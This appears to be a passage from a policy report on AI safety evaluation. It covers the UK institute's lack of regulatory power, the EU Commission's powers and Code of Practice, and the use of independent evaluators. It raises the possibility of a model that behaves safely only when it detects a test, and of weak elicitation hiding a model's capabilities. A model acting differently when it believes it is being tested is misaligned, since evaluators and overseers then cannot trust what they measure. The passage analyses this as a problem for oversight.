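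Government institutes can run their own tests but can't necessarily act on the results. techUK (2024), a trade association, noted that the UK institute was not a regulator and that developers would still decide whether to release their models. Anthropic's policy says its industry recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

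The EU has the more direct powers. From 2 August 2026, the European Commission can request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code is optional, since a company may show compliance in other ways. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, companies that sign it must use independent external evaluators unless they can't find a qualified one or can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. That comparison relies partly on benchmark results, so a company whose tests failed to bring out its model's full capabilities might avoid the outside evaluation that would have revealed the problem.

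Access to the finished model would be enough to check many claims about dangerous capabilities. If a company reports 60% on the hacking tasks and an outside team reaches 95% on hidden ones within a week, the outside team has shown that the company's elicitation was inadequate, without needing to see the training data. Claims about safe behaviour are harder to check from outside. An evaluator who tries a thousand new scenarios and finds no misbehaviour still doesn't know whether the model is safe or only behaves safely when it detects a test.
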